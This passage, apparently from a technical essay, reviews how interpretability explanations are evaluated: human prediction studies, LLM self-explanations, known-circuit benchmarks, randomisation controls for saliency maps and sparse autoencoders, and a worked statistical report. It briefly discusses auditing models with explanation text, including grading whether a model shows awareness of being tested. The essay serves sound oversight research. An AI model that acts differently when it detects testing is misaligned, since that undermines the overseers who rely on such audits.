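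Larger networks haven't made behaviour easier to predict from explanations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with between 7 million and 89 million parameters. Participants saw examples of what activated a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the examples were photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest one, and feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for every network.

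The 80% applies only to the easiest version of the test, in which one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in the whole collection and the other was among the least. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. Scoring neuron labels only on passages that strongly activate the neuron has the same problem.

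Testing explanations on people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Testing an autoencoder with millions of features would cost far more, which is why researchers use models in place of human readers. Other researchers can use the study's data, including 76,000 answers that passed quality checks, to test whether an automated score agrees with people.

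### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up contributions from features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

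As expected, people predicted the model best when it had two features and visible weights. They predicted it worst when it had eight features and visible weights, even worse than when the weights were hidden. On ordinary apartments, people didn't follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the other versions, although the model's estimates were more accurate than their own.

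The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The later experiments suggest that people with visible weights overlooked the odd layout because they had too much to look at. They corrected the model better when they had estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's estimate. When a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. Auditors might benefit from writing down their own reading of a transcript before they open the NLA text, though auditing an AI is very different from pricing apartments.

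Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, questioned whether predicting a model is a good test. Their participants saw pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. In one experiment, people predicted the AI's judgement, and in the other they made the judgement themselves and could use the AI's recommendation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

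When people had to predict the AI's decisions, they trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. When they had to make the decisions themselves, they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they noticed the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A designer who relied on the preferences of the real system's users would therefore have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people missed more errors with them.

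Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it, which is a good reason to test the real task as well. But the reversal they report concerns trust and preference, so it is stronger evidence against ratings than against measuring how accurately people predict a model. They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw explanations that revealed the bias.

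### Explanations that models write

Explanations in fluent text could be easier to use than weights or heat maps, but also more misleading. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 gave of its own answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

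| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. With them, people gave about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. The human results are too weak to support Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for model judges. Accuracy rose by 6 points on questions that came with extra facts and fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

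The participants' comments suggest why the effect was uneven. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that people could apply to the new question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to infer that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

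Model judges benefited much more from the explanations than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker judge gained about 31 points and a stronger one about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable with the human result, because the judges could decline to guess and the explanations may have made them guess more often. At least in this experiment, the judge was also a poor substitute for a person. On the questions that people also answered, it made the same prediction as the human participant about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered yes or no at random.

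The main evidence about what NLA text conveys comes from model judges and readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their grader against a small hand-graded sample, but only on whether an NLA text indicated that the model was aware of being tested. This check doesn't show whether a person could use the text to predict what the model would do next.

Research on training models to explain themselves can also be done without human readers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught models to describe their own features and activations, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. This makes it practical to train on tens of thousands of examples, but a description can match those results without helping a person predict the model's behaviour.

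### True explanations that don't help, and false ones that do

The main objection to testing explanations on people is that the score depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. People can predict badly from a correct explanation because it is too complicated to use, or predict well from a false one. Suppose a model approves loans based on postcode, but people are told that it uses income. If the two criteria give the same decision for 90% of applicants, a person who believes the explanation will predict 90% of the decisions correctly.

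The reply is that explanations are for people, so an explanation nobody can use has failed even if it is true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further, defining an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Hong and Roth are more careful, pointing out that an explanation can improve people's predictions without describing how the model reached its answer.

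The reply is convincing about usefulness, but researchers still need to test separately whether an explanation is true. The false loan explanation would be good enough for someone who only wanted to predict decisions about similar applicants, but harmful to someone checking for discrimination by neighbourhood. Researchers can show that the explanation is false by choosing applicants whose postcode and income suggest opposite decisions, because anyone who relies on it will then predict wrongly every time.

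If people can't predict a model's behaviour from an explanation that other tests support, researchers can keep its content and change the presentation, for instance by shortening it, giving readers practice or pointing out unusual cases. The note about odd apartments helped in this way without changing the model or its weights. If auditors still can't use the explanation after such changes, it may still suit an automated monitor, but researchers shouldn't rely on it for human oversight.

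## Checking that the measure can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

Every test described so far assumes that a wrong explanation would score worse than a right one. Researchers can check this with controls, much as a laboratory tries out a medical test on people it knows to be ill or healthy. In a positive control, researchers already know the right explanation, so that explanation should score well. In a negative control, there is nothing for an explanation to get right, so a high score means the test is measuring something other than correctness.

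### Networks with known algorithms

The surest way to know which algorithm a network uses is to build the network from that algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and feed-forward layers can do. For example, a program might compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One layer can mark each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head can then average the marks. The compiler puts each step in a known component, so researchers can compare a proposed circuit with the true one, edge by edge.

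However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones. They therefore trained more ordinary networks to follow the compiled programs. During training, they swapped internal states between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's.

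Those swaps alone are not enough, as an invented network shows. It should triple a number x and add 2, and the intended circuit has one component, which holds 3x. The network also has two spare components, which hold x and 2 − x, and it adds all three. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source:

| Component swapped | Network's output | Output if the circuit were complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
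| The one holding 3x | 14 | 14 |
| The spare holding x | 8 | 5 |

Interchange accuracy measures how often swapping components in the circuit gives the predicted output. It can therefore be 100% even when the explanation leaves out a component that affects the output. Gupta and colleagues found this in networks they had trained by swapping only components in the intended circuit. For their benchmark, they also swapped components outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output.

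Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 follow small programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods of finding circuits. They scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well the method ranked edges in the true circuit above other edges. ACDC, which keeps only the edges whose removal changes the output, beat three of the others. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of those three, a method that learns which components to keep.

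The remaining method uses gradients averaged over several points to estimate the effect of each removal. Its scores were not statistically different from ACDC's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is just as good, but a test on 16 small networks could easily miss a real difference. The way the networks were trained also left them with very small gradients, which may have disadvantaged gradient-based methods, so the ranking might change on ordinary networks.

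The benchmark also tests the choice of replacement values. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, other components did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely right, or that setting activations to zero itself disrupts the model, as studies of ablation have found.

These networks resemble trained ones more than compiled networks do. Their weights have a similar distribution, and their accuracy responds more like a trained network's when researchers remove the parts ACDC rejects. But each is tiny and does only one task. A method that fails on them probably won't work on a large language model, while success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on one.

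These networks have too few features to test sparse autoencoders, which need a different positive control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, with exactly 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. An autoencoder with a good FVE could therefore still miss a rare concept that an auditor is looking for.

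### Networks with nothing to explain

The best-known negative control comes from research on heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and remade the maps. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases.

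Maps based on plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

For some other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In one case, where the network had to recognise a bird, they first took account of whether each region counted for or against the answer. The correlation between the old and new maps then fell to about zero as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored whether regions counted for or against the answer, the maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the bird. Researchers should therefore decide how to measure the change before they run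 a control.

The result of the randomisation test also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and passed the test, because its maps looked different from those for a random network. Plain gradients passed too. In a photograph of a single object, there is little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network has learned. Failing the test therefore shows that a method can't tell a trained network from a random one on those pictures, but it might be able to on others.

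Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random noise that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the original and random versions, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped. When they instead gave a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect some failures.

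The high scores don't mean that the labels were wrong. In one untrained network, a feature responded to the word "papers", and its label correctly described uses of that word. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned something about papers. A random layer can preserve structure that was already in the text. If an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the few concepts present and D gives each one a direction, then multiplying by random weights W gives

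Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the short list z stays the same, and an autoencoder may still be able to find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a simple additional measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over different words. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones. Only trained models had features that responded to many different words and also had accurate labels.

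Earlier research found that label scores do separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. They claim only that a high average label score can't establish that autoencoders find something of value in trained models. Their random-network control doesn't work for loss recovered, because a random network predicts text badly whether or not an explanation replaces its activations.

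Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This version's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also did about as well as the normal one on a test of editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. They conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

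That conclusion is too broad for label scores. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with almost any other pattern (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). More importantly, a random baseline is informative only if it randomises whatever the score depends on. A label describes when a feature activates, which the autoencoder's encoder determines, and the encoder was trained without constraint. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of labels scored above 0.7.

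### Shuffling explanations and swapping activations

Another easy control is to give each feature some other feature's label and run the test again. The score should fall to chance. If guessing gets 50% but shuffled labels get 60%, the reader must be using some other clue, perhaps that activating passages tend to be longer, and 60% is the fairer baseline.

Shuffled explanations are easy to beat because most of them are about a completely different subject. Wrong explanations that are close to the right one were much harder to beat in Denamganaï's line-up, so researchers should include them as well.

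The opposite control keeps the explanations the same and swaps the activation. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tried to read whole phrases from activations. One of their prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A model should infer "black hole" before it reaches the answer, "event horizon". Their method uses the prompt and clues from the activation to propose candidate phrases, then ranks them by how well a direction for each phrase matches the activation.

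Because the first step uses the prompt, the method might find the right phrase without getting it from the activation. When Gong and colleagues gave the models the prompt and the phrase's first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. They therefore kept the candidates and their directions fixed, and replaced the activation with one from a matching prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the new concept, so it depended on the activation. Researchers could run the same control on an NLA by fixing a list of candidate texts, switching from an activation about a planned "rabbit" to one about a planned "mouse", and checking that the best match changes.

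Gong and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's answer. They counted a trial as a success if the answer for the new concept entered the model's ten most likely tokens and the original answer dropped out. Adding the new concept's direction succeeded in 7% to 55% of trials, depending on the model and the version of the method. Adding random directions of the same size succeeded in at most 1.6%. Removing the old concept as well raised the rate to between 16% and 59%, but the random control only added a direction, so the fair comparison is with the 7% to 55% range. A stricter control would add the direction for a third concept, since a real concept's direction might disturb the answer more than a random one does.

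### Reporting a result

Morcos and Leavitt criticize interpretability research for often failing to specify which outcome would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. They also warn that many small choices, such as which data to exclude, let researchers find what they expect. A good report states which outcomes would count for and against the hypothesis and lists the choices the researchers made.

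Suppose that somebody labels a feature "apologies in customer-service emails". The main rival is the broader label "customer-service emails". In a detection test, a language model judges the same 200 passages with each label. With invented numbers, the report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English web text, the feature activates on apologies in customer-service emails |
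| Inputs | 100 passages that activate the feature; 50 customer-service emails and 50 unrelated passages that don't |
| Baseline | 50% for guessing, 51% for shuffled labels |
| Score | 170 of 200 correct, or 85% (95% interval 80% to 90%) |
| Best wrong explanation | The broader label, with 156 of 200 correct, or 78% (72% to 84%) |
| Difference | 7 points (0.1 to 13.9) |
| Sensitivity | From −7 to +21 points, depending on how many of the non-activating passages are customer-service emails |

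The interval for the difference requires more than the two percentages, because the model judged the same passages with both labels. Let n be the number of passages, b the number that only the proposed label got right, and c the number that only the rival got right. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here, b − c must be 14. If b is 32 and c is 18, the standard error is √(50 − 0.98) / 200 = 0.035, or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is 7 ± 6.9 points. If the researchers had used a separate set of 200 passages for each label, the interval would have been 7 ± 7.6 points. Both calculations assume that the passages are independent. If several came from the same document, the true interval would be wider.

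The lead is therefore uncertain. The interval only just excludes zero, and an exact test of 32 against 18 gives a p-value of 0.065, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. At the same rate of disagreement, the researchers would need about 1,050 passages to estimate the difference to within 3 points. The breakdown is more informative:

| Passages | Correct with proposed label | Correct with broader label |
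|---|---|---|
| 100 that activate the feature | 82 | 96 |
| 50 customer-service emails that don't | 38 | 10 |
| 50 unrelated passages that don't | 50 | 50 |

The rival label is clearly too broad, because it matches 40 of the 50 customer-service emails that don't activate the feature. But the proposed label seems too narrow, because it misses 18 activating passages. The mix of test passages determines which error matters more. If all the non-activating passages had been unrelated, the rival would have scored 98% and the proposed label 91%. If they had all been customer-service emails, the proposed label would have scored 79% and the rival 58%. At these rates, the two labels tie when a quarter of the non-activating passages are emails.

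The researchers shouldn't adopt either label yet. They should read the 18 missed passages, write a better label (perhaps the feature also responds to offers of a refund), and test it on new passages. They should also repeat the test with a different judge model and a different threshold for counting a feature as active, because those choices are arbitrary too.

### Choosing two tests

Even a large lead on this test wouldn't show how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Other tests have gaps too, so it helps to choose a second one from a different family.

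| Explanation | First test | What it could miss | Second test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Behaviour: ablate everything outside it | Backup components that matter only when others fail | Information: probe its components for what they supposedly carry | Information that is present but unused |
| Algorithm with a map to internal states | Behaviour: swap states on new inputs | A pathway that is active only during swaps | Reader: predict the model's outputs from the algorithm | A different algorithm with the same outputs |
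| Label for a neuron or feature | Reader: detection with closely related passages | A wrong account of the feature's effect | Behaviour: change the feature and check the predicted effect | A correct label for a feature that matters only together with others |
| Sparse autoencoder | Behaviour: use its reconstruction in the model | Damage to rarely used abilities | Information: FVE with the dominant direction removed | Features that rebuild the activation but don't match the model's own |
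| Whole translation | Information: rebuild the activation with an independent reconstructor | False details that hardly affect the match | Reader: predict behaviour with the transcript, with and without the translation | Knowledge that came from the verbaliser |
| One statement in a translation | Information: change it and rebuild the activation | A true statement that the text repeats elsewhere | Behaviour: steer the model with the resulting difference | Whether the state is a belief or only influences the output |
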